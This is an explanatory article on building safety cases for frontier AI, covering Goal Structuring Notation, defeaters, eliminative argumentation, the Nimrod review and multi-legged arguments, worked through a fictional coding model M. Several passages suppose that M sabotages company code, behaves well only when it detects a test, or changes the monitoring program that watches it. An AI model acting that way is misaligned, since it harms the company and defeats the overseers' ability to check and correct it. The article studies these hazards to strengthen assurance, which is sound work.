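# Safety arguments for advanced AI that start from a claim, from doubts or from evidence

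## What a safety case argues and where the dispute lies

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer then examines it, and a regulator or board of directors makes the decision. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, and since about 2024 researchers have worked on writing them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. For properties other than safety, such as security, engineers use the wider term "assurance case".

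*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The argument must also be about outcomes, so a developer that ran the best available tests must still explain why the results show that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners think they are.

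Some definitions of a safety case put the evidence first and others the argument, but a case needs both. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes "a documented body of evidence" that provides a convincing and valid argument, while Buhl and colleagues describe an argument supported by evidence. The *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers called the SCSC, describes an "evidence without argument" problem, in which projects hand over many safety reports without explaining what the reports are meant to demonstrate.

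### Claims, side-claims and evidence

This section and the discussion of each method use the same fictional example. A company has trained M, a model that writes, edits and runs code. It wants its own engineers to use M for six months before deciding whether to sell it. M will be able to read and change the company's code and run programs on its servers. The safety team has to support the claim that using M inside the company for six months will not cause severe harm. Severe harm means loss of life, or damage above one billion dollars, to anyone inside or outside the company.

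That statement is the top claim, the one that the whole case exists to establish. No single test could establish it, so the team replaces it with smaller subclaims:

- M will not sabotage the company's code or systems in a way that leads to severe harm.
- M will not give an employee the means to carry out a severely harmful attack.
- M will not leak secrets with which outsiders could cause severe harm.

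Replacing one claim with several in this way is called decomposition. The evidence is at the bottom of the structure and can be test results, logs, audits or expert judgements. For the sabotage subclaim, suppose testers told M to slip a hidden flaw past the company's code reviewers, and M failed in all 200 attempts.

The subclaims do not yet add up to the top claim. They do so only if severe harm could come about in no other way, and that is a further claim, about the argument itself. Safety engineers call a claim that justifies a step in this manner a side-claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, write such a step as an implication:

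side-claim ∧ subclaim₁ ∧ … ∧ subclaimₙ ⊃ parent claim

If everything on the left is true, so is the parent claim, but the parent claim can still be true if something on the left is false. If M turns out to be able to sabotage the code, for example, the top claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, since M might have the ability and do no severe harm in six months. Inferring that the top claim is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

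Bloomfield and colleagues use a household example to show how much an argument can depend on a side-claim. An electrician wants to show that a new light is OK and breaks this into three claims, that the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. All three may be true today, but any of the parts could fail next month, and if "OK" was meant to cover next month, the list is incomplete. Checking the parts more carefully would not expose the gap, because the fault lies in the side-claim that these are the only cases to consider.

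Some side-claims concern timing rather than missing items. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) imagine a developer who claims that it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The subclaims supporting this claim cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. They establish the seven-day limit only if these activities follow one another without delay. The side-claim states this condition explicitly, which lets a reviewer question it.

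### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of the case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what each attacks, and the example of M includes one of each.

- A rebutting defeater attacks a claim directly: "In a trial last month, M sabotaged the company's payment system."
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: "The testers ran the 200 attempts on an earlier version of M."
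- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from evidence to claim: "The test results are accurate, but each attempt lasted under an hour, and engineers will leave M working alone for days."

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses a software example to separate undermining from undercutting, which are easy to confuse. A team infers that a program is reliable because static analysis, an automatic inspection of code without running it, found no errors. If the tool missed errors it should have found, the evidence is bad and the inference is undermined. Even if the tool missed nothing it could detect, the program may still contain timing or design errors, which static analysis cannot detect. The inference is then undercut, because the evidence is good but the conclusion does not follow from it. More careful static analysis would resolve the undermining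 doubt but not the undercutting one.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting, instead of three. There, "undercutting" covers any reason to doubt a claim that falls short of a reason to believe its opposite.

Goodenough lists several ways a developer can respond to evidence against a claim. The developer can fix the system or restrict the claim, for instance by forbidding engineers to leave M unattended. It can also show that the evidence was mistaken, or accept the evidence and the lower confidence that results. A doubt that the developer knowingly accepts, with reasons, is called a residual doubt.

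### Where the author begins

Nearly every method includes these parts in some form, but the methods differ on which part an author should write down first.

An author who starts from the claim first makes the top claim precise. For M, that means settling what counts as severe, who may use the model and what it can access. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch, for example, defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The author then divides the top claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and keeps dividing until each is small enough for evidence to support. These claims determine which tests the company runs. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the diagram notation defined in the SCSC's standard, has a step-by-step method for working from the top claim down.

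An author who starts from doubts first lists every reason to think that M will cause severe harm, then works to eliminate each one. For example, M may behave well only when it detects a test, an engineer may paste its code into a live system without reading it, or an intruder may take over its account. Goodenough defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so eliminating doubts increases confidence. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software vendor's engineers record all their doubts about a system and argue that it is unsafe. QNX wants confirmation bias, people's tendency to find what they are looking for, to help its engineers find faults.

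The third possible starting point is existing evidence, which the company might have if it tested M for months without planning to write a safety case. Under the SCSC's standard, the author asks what property of the system each piece of evidence demonstrates and writes that down as a narrow claim. The 200 failed attempts support the claim "M did not get a hidden flaw past reviewers in 200 attempts", which is much weaker than "M cannot sabotage our code". Next the author looks for higher claims that several narrow ones could support together. The SCSC warns against jumping too quickly to the desired conclusion and against bending evidence to fit claims it doesn't directly address. It recommends the method only to people experienced in building such arguments, because spotting useful combinations takes skill.

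### The order of building and the finished form

People who disagree about safety cases often confuse the order in which someone builds a case with the form reviewers finally see.

The SCSC's procedure for working from evidence makes the difference plain. It has seven steps:

1. Identify the evidence.
2. Infer the claims that the evidence directly supports.
3. Derive higher claims from these.
4. Describe how each layer supports the one above.
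5. Add the necessary context.
6. Check back down the structure for completeness.
7. Join the result to a known top claim.

The finished diagram runs from the top claim down to the evidence, even if the author didn't start with the claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also allows authors to build these diagrams from the top down or from the bottom up. A reviewer who receives only the diagram cannot tell which way its author worked.

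Starting from doubts can change the form of the finished case. Bloomfield and colleagues let authors attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of a case while they are building or examining it. After they have dealt with it, the defeater stays in the file as commentary for later readers, and the main argument is still a positive one, that M is safe because these claims hold. Eliminative argumentation, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "a contrary approach", gives doubts a larger role. The author states the negative claim, that M will cause severe harm, and refutes every reason that could make it true, so the refutations make up the whole argument.

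The two forms have the same logical aim. In classical logic, refuting "the system is unsafe" establishes "the system is safe", and arguing by elimination requires a complete list of reasons for danger just as decomposition requires a complete list of subclaims. Any reason to prefer one form must therefore concern what authors think of and what reviewers manage to check when they use it. The form of the final argument also doesn't determine the order of the work. The team responsible for M could spend its first month collecting doubts and then present a wholly positive case, or begin with a decomposition and add defeaters only when a reviewer objects.

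Inconsistent use of the term "bottom-up" adds to the confusion. In the SCSC's standard, it means building an argument from the available evidence. Bishop and colleagues use it to mean showing that a system's known vulnerabilities do no harm, which is closer to starting from doubts. They list this approach alongside arguing from goals and complying with accepted standards, and note that one justification can combine them.

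### What general-purpose AI changes

A safety case for a conventional component can start from specific claims. Bishop and colleagues discuss smart sensors, devices that measure something and process the measurement with built-in software. One can claim that such a sensor meets its published specification, then make further claims about its accuracy, timing, reliability and ways of failing. Their examples for whole systems include shutting down a plant when the temperature exceeds 500 degrees and keeping aircraft more than two miles apart. A team can break down and test each of these requirements.

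M has no document of that kind. The company can specify what it wants from M, but no specification lists what the trained model will do with every request, so there is no full description to divide into parts. Its developers learn what M can do largely by testing it after training, and its abilities can change even when the model itself stays the same. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore leaves a margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Once the system has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

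The system's uses are also open-ended. Buhl and colleagues expect that a frontier AI safety case will often cover a widespread release to many users. Keeping M inside one company narrows the range of uses, but an engineer who can ask for any program can still ask for one that nobody on the safety team had in mind. Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but no such standard exists for frontier AI.

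All of this bears on the side-claim that the list is complete. Engineers who favour starting from the claim hold that an explicit goal can accommodate fast-changing technology and different ways of meeting that goal. Bishop and colleagues give this as the reason for the shift away from relying on standards alone. Proponents of eliminative argumentation answer that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to conclude that it is, and that confidence should come from raising doubts and removing them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, concedes the danger of confirmation bias. It keeps the positive argument but also requires a systematic, documented search for defeaters. Others would start from the available evidence. Some of them would still build a safety case from it, while some AI safety researchers would prefer developers to publish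 risk reports, which set out the evidence for and against danger without having to conclude that the system is safe.

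## 1998 to 2021: arguing downward from a top claim

Engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. York's account, *The Goal Structuring Notation*, reports that early industrial users such as Rolls-Royce got promising results but applied the notation inconsistently. In 1998 Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety*, defined the symbols more clearly and gave a six-step method for building an argument from the top claim down. Version 1 of the *GSN Community Standard* (2011) included the method, and version 3 (2021) keeps it alongside a method for building upward.

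### The elements of a goal structure

A GSN diagram, or goal structure, has six main elements:

- A goal (a rectangle) states a claim.
- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a goal follows from the goals beneath it.
- A solution (a circle) refers to an item of evidence.
- A context supplies definitions or background that limit what a goal or strategy covers.
- An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement that the author relies on without supporting it.
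- A justification (an oval marked J) gives the author's reason for a claim or strategy.

Solid-headed arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach contexts, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has left it undeveloped, with no argument beneath it.

GSN has no special element for the side-claim that a list of subclaims is complete. A strategy only describes a step, and under the SCSC's rules, deleting every strategy should leave the argument intact. In one of the standard's examples, a strategy of eliminating all hazards rests on the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". Assumptions in GSN have no supporting argument by definition, but an author who wants to defend this one can write it as a goal and support it. Version 3 also lets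 the author attach a separate argument about confidence to the link between the strategy and the hazard list.

### Kelly's six steps

The method repeats six steps until every branch ends in evidence. The safety team for M, the coding model, would begin like this:

1. **Identify the goal.** The team writes "Using M inside the company for six months will not cause severe harm."
2. **State the basis of the goal.** It attaches contexts that specify the version of M, its access to the company's servers and the meaning of "severe harm". These apply to every goal below.
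3. **Choose a strategy.** It decides to argue that each identified hazard is under control.
4. **State the basis of the strategy.** It attaches the hazard list and the assumption that the list is complete.
5. **Carry out the strategy.** It writes one goal for each hazard (sabotage, help with attacks, leaked secrets) and returns to step 1 with each.
6. **Cite a solution.** When evidence can support a goal directly, the team cites it and the branch ends.

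The SCSC warns against setting the top goal too low. If the top goal were "Engineers review all of M's code", the diagram would omit the reason for the reviews, and a reader would have no place in it to ask whether reviews are enough.

The team now repeats the steps for the sabotage goal, this time dividing it by safeguard. The new goals are that reviewers catch hidden flaws before M's code runs, that a monitoring program stops M when it strays from its task, and that M cannot approve its own changes. The team supports the first with a narrower goal, "M did not get a hidden flaw past reviewers in 200 attempts", and supports that goal with the test report. The SCSC recommends that the goal directly above a solution state exactly what the evidence shows.

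If the team forgets a hazard, the top claim may be false even though every goal in the diagram is true. Forgetting to mention a safeguard is less serious, because M is then safer than the case claims. The difficulty with safeguards is showing that the listed ones are strong enough together.

Authors often reach the bottom of a branch and find that the evidence doesn't support the claim there. Each of the 200 attempts lasted under an hour, but engineers will leave M working for days. If the team cannot run longer tests, the SCSC advises weakening the lowest claim until it matches the evidence, then working back up and revising every claim that relied on it. The sabotage goal and the top claim would then cover only short tasks. The company would have to limit M to short tasks or admit that its safety case does not cover the use it has planned.

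### Building upward in the same notation

An author using GSN can also build the argument upward from evidence. The SCSC's standard gives seven steps for this, adapted from Kelly's six, and illustrates them with a fault tree analysis, which works out the combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard. The author infers from the analysis's conclusions that the hazardous failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and from its introduction that the analysts followed a company standard. Together, these claims support a higher goal, that the system meets its required failure rate.

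The author then describes the strategy, which combines evidence about the product with evidence about the process, and attaches the requirements document as context. Checking back down the argument can reveal missing support, such as evidence that the analysts were competent or that no common cause could make several parts fail at once. Finally, the author joins the fragment to the known top claim that the system is acceptably safe. In the SCSC's example, that claim also needs the goal "All relevant hazards are identified", which the fault tree does not support.

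An author working upward seldom has a choice about how to divide a claim, because the evidence already exists. The SCSC expects this method to rarely produce a complete goal structure. If M's developers had only old test logs, they could infer a good deal about code review, but they might not notice that nobody had tested for leaked secrets until they checked the result against the top claim. In practice, authors mix the two directions. When a downward argument runs out of evidence, the SCSC tells the author to work upward to find out what the evidence does support.

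### What working downward offers

An author who works downward knows what each test is for before anyone runs it. To support the goal about M's reviewers, for example, the author needs tests that involve the people who will review M's work and use tasks as long as those M will do. A team that starts from existing results is limited to the tests its colleagues chose to run.

The links also help after the work is finished. If engineers learn that the testers used an earlier version of M, they can follow the arrows up from the 200 attempts to every claim that depends on them. Undeveloped goals show reviewers where support is missing. The SCSC reports that reviewers who receive a case without a clear structure must do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument, and that they often comment more on its presentation than on its content. Much of this benefit comes from the notation, so a diagram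 built upward is just as traceable. Working downward also exposes gaps early, while the team can still plan tests to fill them.

The diagram shows gaps only beneath goals that somebody wrote down. If nobody listed a hazard, the diagram has no rectangle for it, and so no diamond to mark it as undeveloped.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000.

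Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which reduced the safety case to a paperwork exercise. *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a summary of the review by the consultancy Risktec, lists design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 that contributed to the loss, and earlier incidents that should have served as warnings.

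Haddon-Cave also criticised consultants for producing yards-long GSN charts that became an end in themselves. In a 2013 speech to the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference, he described the safety case as "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". His review proposed "risk cases" instead, a name that does not already imply safety.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) credits Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, with the more general objection that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

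Leveson is also concerned about the people who review the case. In a mailing-list discussion, *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Andrew Rae reported her view that safety cases lead regulators to think like the presenters when they should be acting as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same cases for the same equipment under both regimes, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. These replies weaken the claim that safety cases are worse than other forms of certification, but they rest on personal impressions, which make confirmation bias hard to detect.

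Safety arguments also take time to write. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Its example is the loss of the Nimrod. By its account, the inquiry put much of the blame on safety cases themselves.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

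In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for errors of reasoning in three public safety cases, two on European air traffic and one on an underground store for radioactive waste in Switzerland. Two of the researchers read each case separately and then agreed on which passages were fallacious. They found 29 fallacies in nine pages of GSN on reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, 14 in two pages of GSN on managing the whole European airspace, and 2 in the waste case.

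Many of the 29 were claims with irrelevant support. One goal was the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one of the four statements beneath it was relevant to validity. The other three were about the authorities having specified various parts of the training programme. The branch looked complete because every box had something under it.

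One argument in the airspace case was that each region of the airspace was safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition, which means inferring that a whole has some property because its parts do, while ignoring how the parts interact. The team for M could make the same mistake with its safeguards. Its monitoring program might pass every test on its own, but M can change the company's code, which includes the monitoring program.

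The counts do not establish a general error rate, because the sample was small, both air traffic cases were preliminary, and most of the 29 fallacies came from one faulty inference that recurred throughout the argument. The study also did not examine whether the systems themselves were safe. The disagreement between reviewers may matter more. In the case with 29 fallacies, one reader found 15 and the other 18, with only four in common. Each also flagged two ambiguous passages, with no overlap. A company that relies on one careful reader should expect that reader to miss many of its mistakes.

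### Recording challenges in the diagram

Version 3 of the SCSC's standard added a "dialectic extension" for writing objections into a goal structure. The SCSC's slides on the changes introduce it with a reference to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias. An objection can be a claim with its own supporting argument or a reference to contrary evidence. The standard draws these as ordinary goals and solutions in a challenging role, but one software tool, described in jonasthewolf's *Dialectic Extension*, labels them counter-goals and counter-solutions. A dashed arrow connects the objection to its target, which can be any element or link. If the objection succeeds, the author crosses out the target to show that it is defeated.

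If a reviewer of M's case objects that the sabotage attempts were too short, that objection is an undercutting defeater. Its arrow should point to the inference from "M did not get a hidden flaw past reviewers in 200 attempts" to "reviewers catch hidden flaws", rather than to the test report. When several goals jointly support one parent, GSN treats their support as a single inference, so an objector has to challenge the strategy that connects them to the parent.

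The team can challenge the objection, for example with results from week-long tests. If the results hold up, the team crosses out the objection and restores its target. If the objection stands, the SCSC leaves it to experts to judge how it affects the goals above it, and suggests recording their reasons in accompanying text. A parent goal may still be supported, but less strongly, or it may still be true but need a new argument. An objection may also stay in the finished diagram as a residual doubt.

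### Whether decomposition is to blame

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod and the fallacies are examples of poor work, which would weaken any method. Haddon-Cave's findings support them on the Nimrod. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him as saying that a safety case drawn up with "proper skill, care and attention" would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. He faults the way people made one safety case, which is a narrower criticism than the MIT Energy Initiative's reading. Arguing upward from evidence might have done no better, since the most obvious evidence would have been 30 years of successful flights.

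The reply works less well as a defence of Kelly's steps. At step 3, the SCSC tells authors to ask what reasons there are for saying the goal is true, and what statements would convince the reader. Neither question is about what could make the goal false. An author who already believes the system is safe can answer both honestly without looking for a missing hazard. If the argument then covers "all identified hazards", the diagram leaves out the missing one even though every branch ends in evidence. This danger is greater for M than for an industrial press, because nobody has a full description of what M can do from which to list hazards.

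Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, and note that for most safety activities nobody has established whether they are effective and worth their cost. The Nimrod Review and the study of fallacies give good reason to think that decomposition will not correct this bias, but they cannot show that decomposition causes it, because neither compares cases built downward with cases built in another way.

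The SCSC now recommends that authors question their own argument as they build it, but the six steps do not include a search for objections. Eliminative argumentation, which researchers developed in the years after the Nimrod Review, makes that search the main task.

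## 2003 to 2007: several lines of argument for one claim

An argument built downward from a claim can fail at a single step. If the 200 failed attempts are the only support for the sabotage claim for M, one false assumption by the testers leaves the claim unsupported. Engineers guard against this by adding another argument for the same claim, with different evidence and assumptions. They call each argument a leg, and researchers later proposed using multiple legs in AI safety cases.

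Any one leg would be enough to establish the claim if its reasoning held. Subclaims work differently, because M's top claim needs all three of its subclaims and doubts about them therefore add up.

Engineers had for years used several lines of argument, or legs, to support one claim without a theory of how much the legs help. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) pointed this out in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, a later version of their 2003 conference paper *Multi-legged Arguments*, and took their idea for a theory from safety equipment. A reactor may have two protection channels, one measuring temperature and the other pressure, and either can shut it down. The reactor is unprotected only if both channels fail. Similarly, a safety argument with two legs may fail only if both legs fail.

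Bloomfield and Littlewood give two reasons for adding another leg. The first is that the existing leg may rest on a false assumption. For example, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification assumes that the specification matches what the engineers wanted, and tests against the engineers' requirements can make that assumption more believable. The second is that the evidence may be too weak. If nobody can run enough tests to support the claim, an analysis of the code can add support.

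In practice the legs take very different forms. Some cases pair a proof with testing. Others pair evidence about how engineers developed a system with an examination of the finished product, or add a simple leg to make up for known weaknesses in a complicated one. Sometimes the legs use the same evidence, which two teams of experts analyse without talking to each other. Bloomfield and Littlewood found no agreement on which of these works best.

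### Doubt within one leg

In this theory, confidence is the probability an expert assigns to a claim being true, and doubt is the probability that it is false. A leg consists of a claim, some evidence and the assumptions that connect them.

Bloomfield and Littlewood's example is the software of a protection system, with the claim that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it. If engineers run 4,603 test demands without a failure, they can have 99% confidence in the claim. This assumes that the test demands are independent of each other and representative of real ones. Write α for the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and p for the probability that they are false. If one pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

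doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

With α and p both at 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, twice the doubt that the tests alone would leave. Further tests reduce α but not p, so the limit never falls below 0.01. Similarly, M's testers could run 2,000 attempts instead of 200 and learn little more if the attempts do not resemble the work that M will do.

### The joint doubt of two legs

The team for M could support the sabotage claim with two legs. In the testing leg, the team argues that M cannot get a hidden flaw past the reviewers, since it failed in all 200 attempts. In the monitoring leg, the team argues that the monitoring program would stop M before any sabotage led to severe harm. A leg fails if its evidence looks good but does not establish the claim. Suppose the team puts the probability of failure at 0.05 for the testing leg and 0.10 for the monitoring leg.

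The claim is true if either leg holds, so it can be false only if both fail. The probability that both fail is therefore the most that the team need doubt the claim. If the legs are independent, meaning that news of one leg's failure would not change anyone's opinion of the other, the team can multiply:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Now suppose that the company's security staff drew up one list of sabotage methods. The testers told M to try the methods on the list, and programmers built the monitor to look for the same ones. Both legs then depend on the assumption that the list includes every method M could use to cause severe harm. The team puts the probability that this assumption is false at 0.04, and accepts that both legs fail if it is. The legs are otherwise independent, and their total doubts are still 0.05 and 0.10. The joint doubt now takes four steps to calculate.

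1. With probability 0.04 the list is incomplete and both legs fail.
2. The other causes of failure account for 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 of the doubt about the testing leg. They matter only if the list is complete, which has probability 0.96. Given a complete list, the testing leg fails with probability 0.01 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.0104.
3. By the same reasoning, the monitoring leg then fails with probability 0.06 ÷ 0.96 = 0.0625.
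4. The probability that the list is complete and both legs fail anyway is 0.96 × 0.0104 × 0.0625, or about 0.0006.

The total is 0.04 + 0.0006, or about 0.041. This is eight times the figure for independent legs and not much better than the 0.05 that the testing leg leaves by itself. If the programmers removed every other weakness from the monitor, the joint doubt would still be 0.04. A third leg that relied on the same list could not reduce it below that, so the team would do better to work on the list.

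Bloomfield and Littlewood's own calculations follow the same pattern. In one, both legs are statistical, with α and p at 0.1, so each alone gives 81% confidence. They assume pessimistically that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. If r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, the joint doubt is at most α(1 − r) + r. Confidence rises to 89.1% when r is 0.01, the value for independent assumptions, but only to 85.5% when r is 0.05. When r is 0.1, the two sets of assumptions are always false together, and the second leg adds no confidence.

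A proof and a set of tests make a better pair. A proof establishes the claim if its assumptions are true, so a 10% chance that they are false leaves 90% confidence. Adding the testing leg, which gives 81% confidence on its own, raises this to 98.1% if the two legs' assumptions are independent.

But Bloomfield and Littlewood do not find independence believable. An engineer who learns that the tests did not represent real use has reason to think the team misunderstood the system, and so to doubt the specification too. If M's testers misjudged how engineers would use it, the people who designed the monitor may have made the same mistake.

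### A model of testing and verification

Littlewood and Wright studied this dependence in more detail in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). They used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of uncertain quantities with probabilities for how each depends on the others. They applied it to an imaginary safety system, again with the claim that the system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands.

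The testing leg runs the program and checks its results against an oracle, a means of judging whether each result is right. The verification leg checks the program mathematically against its specification. The network has six variables: the system's true probability of failure, whether the specification is correct, whether the oracle is correct, the outcomes of testing and verification, and whether to accept the claim. A link between specification and oracle allows for the likelihood that people who got one wrong also got the other wrong.

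Littlewood and Wright looked only at cases in which the tests find no failures and the program passes verification. They kept the mathematics manageable by assuming, pessimistically, that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

In Littlewood and Wright's most favourable example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. Multiplying the doubts would have given 0.014. The size of even this gain depends on a negative association between the legs. Littlewood and Wright describe the association between specification and oracle as positive, but the probabilities they print make it negative. Both are wrong with probability 0.10, whereas independence would give 0.175. With a positive association of the same size, their formula gives a joint doubt of about 0.09. In another of their examples, where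 the association is positive, testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074 and adding verification reduces it only to 0.062.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which good results make the claim less believable. In the simplest case, which involves testing alone, an expert begins with 99.6% confidence in the claim, and that confidence falls to 66.8% after the program passes 17,921 tests without a failure. Such a long run of successes could mean either that the program is very reliable or that the oracle misses failures. Given the beliefs that Littlewood and Wright chose, the tests make a faulty oracle much more likely, which in turn casts doubt on the program.

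Their more surprising example has two legs, each of which raises confidence when used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful verification | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 0.999627 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

An expert who has seen the tests and then hears that verification also succeeded should become less confident in the claim, with doubt rising from under 0.04% to over 3%.

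This happens because the expert was almost sure at the start that the specification was correct, but gave the program only about a 1% chance of being free of faults. Verification against a correct specification would expose nearly every faulty program, so a pass would be unlikely, whereas a pass is certain if the specification is wrong. The successful verification therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, and a wrong oracle would have reported no failures whatever the program did, so the 10,006 clean tests lose much of their value as evidence.

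Verification helps when there are no tests because the expert starts with 20% doubt, and passing verification removes most of it. After the tests, hardly any of that doubt is left, so the suspicion about the specification outweighs the benefit.

Something similar could happen to the team for M. Suppose the monitor raises no alarms in its first month. Monitors usually raise some false alarms, so the absence of any might mean that the monitor isn't receiving M's full activity logs. If the testers used the same logs to score the 200 attempts, they may have missed some that succeeded. A month without alarms would then weaken the testing leg, even though it seems to support the monitoring leg.

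It is unclear how often this happens with real systems. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in their example look unrealistic, especially the near certainty about the specification, and that their pessimistic assumptions may contribute to the effect. They call their results largely neutral on what would happen when real experts judge real systems. They also found no case of the reverse, in which successful tests lower the confidence that verification had given. Still, the example refutes the rule that more supportive evidence always helps. When a leg produces a good result, a reviewer should ask how likely that result would have been if the leg's assumptions were false.

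### Two legs in nuclear regulation

UK nuclear engineers used arguments with several legs before anyone had worked out this theory. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite the Sizewell B power station, whose safety case used two legs to support a claim about how often the software in its main protection system would fail.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects this approach. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, describes a "multi-legged procedure" with two legs. In the first, production excellence, the company shows that it developed the software to current standards, under proper quality management, and tested every function. In the second, independent confidence building, a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software and how the suppliers produced and tested it.

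ONR requires both legs to succeed. If the independent team finds many faults, this also casts doubt on the quality of the production process, so problems in one leg weaken the other. The legs can also overlap, since ONR highly recommends statistical testing and allows it in either.

ONR considers software reliability hard to quantify. It wants the case to rest mainly on deterministic methods, with statistics in support where appropriate, and does not tell inspectors to multiply the doubts. It says that, with current techniques, the best a company can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system is a failure on one in 10,000 demands. It also warns about companies that combine several less reliable computer systems and claim a large reduction in risk from all of them together, because the systems might share software faults that are difficult to find. Bloomfield and Littlewood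 raise the same objection to multiplying the doubts of two legs.

TF SCS's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, calls for evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff. The regulator and the operator must agree at the start of a project on how each type of evidence will contribute to the safety demonstration. TF SCS holds that its positions still apply to AI in nuclear plants, but they may be harder to meet there. Bloomfield and Rushby warn in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that engineers who look for reasons why a finished machine-learning system is safe may find none, because it lacks the structure and design that could provide them.

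### What different legs can establish

A second leg protects a claim against mistakes that affect only one leg. Different people make different mistakes, as Greenwell and colleagues found when their two readers of an air traffic safety case agreed on only four fallacies, so it is worth having a separate team examine even the same evidence.

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. For over a century, physicists around the world checked each other's work and still overestimated the accuracy of their results. If M's developers hired a second team from another AI company, that team would probably have read the same research on sabotage and might overlook the same methods.

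The team can try to choose legs whose assumptions are unlikely to be false together. For example, the monitor could watch for unexpected changes in the company's live systems, whatever method caused them, instead of looking for methods on the list. Bloomfield and Littlewood think engineers may understand the weaknesses of arguments well enough to do this, but they expect that each leg would have to assume less to avoid sharing assumptions, and so would need more evidence to give the same confidence.

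More lines of argument for the sabotage claim, however different, would not reveal a hazard that the team had left out of its decomposition, such as leaked secrets.

The joint doubt is also no more reliable than the estimates used to calculate it. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe giving values to the many probabilities in their formulas as a "huge difficulty". For M, the result depends almost entirely on somebody's judgement that the probability of an incomplete list is 0.04. The team can estimate the doubt about a shared assumption only after noticing the assumption, and to notice this one, somebody has to ask what could make the tests and the monitor fail together.

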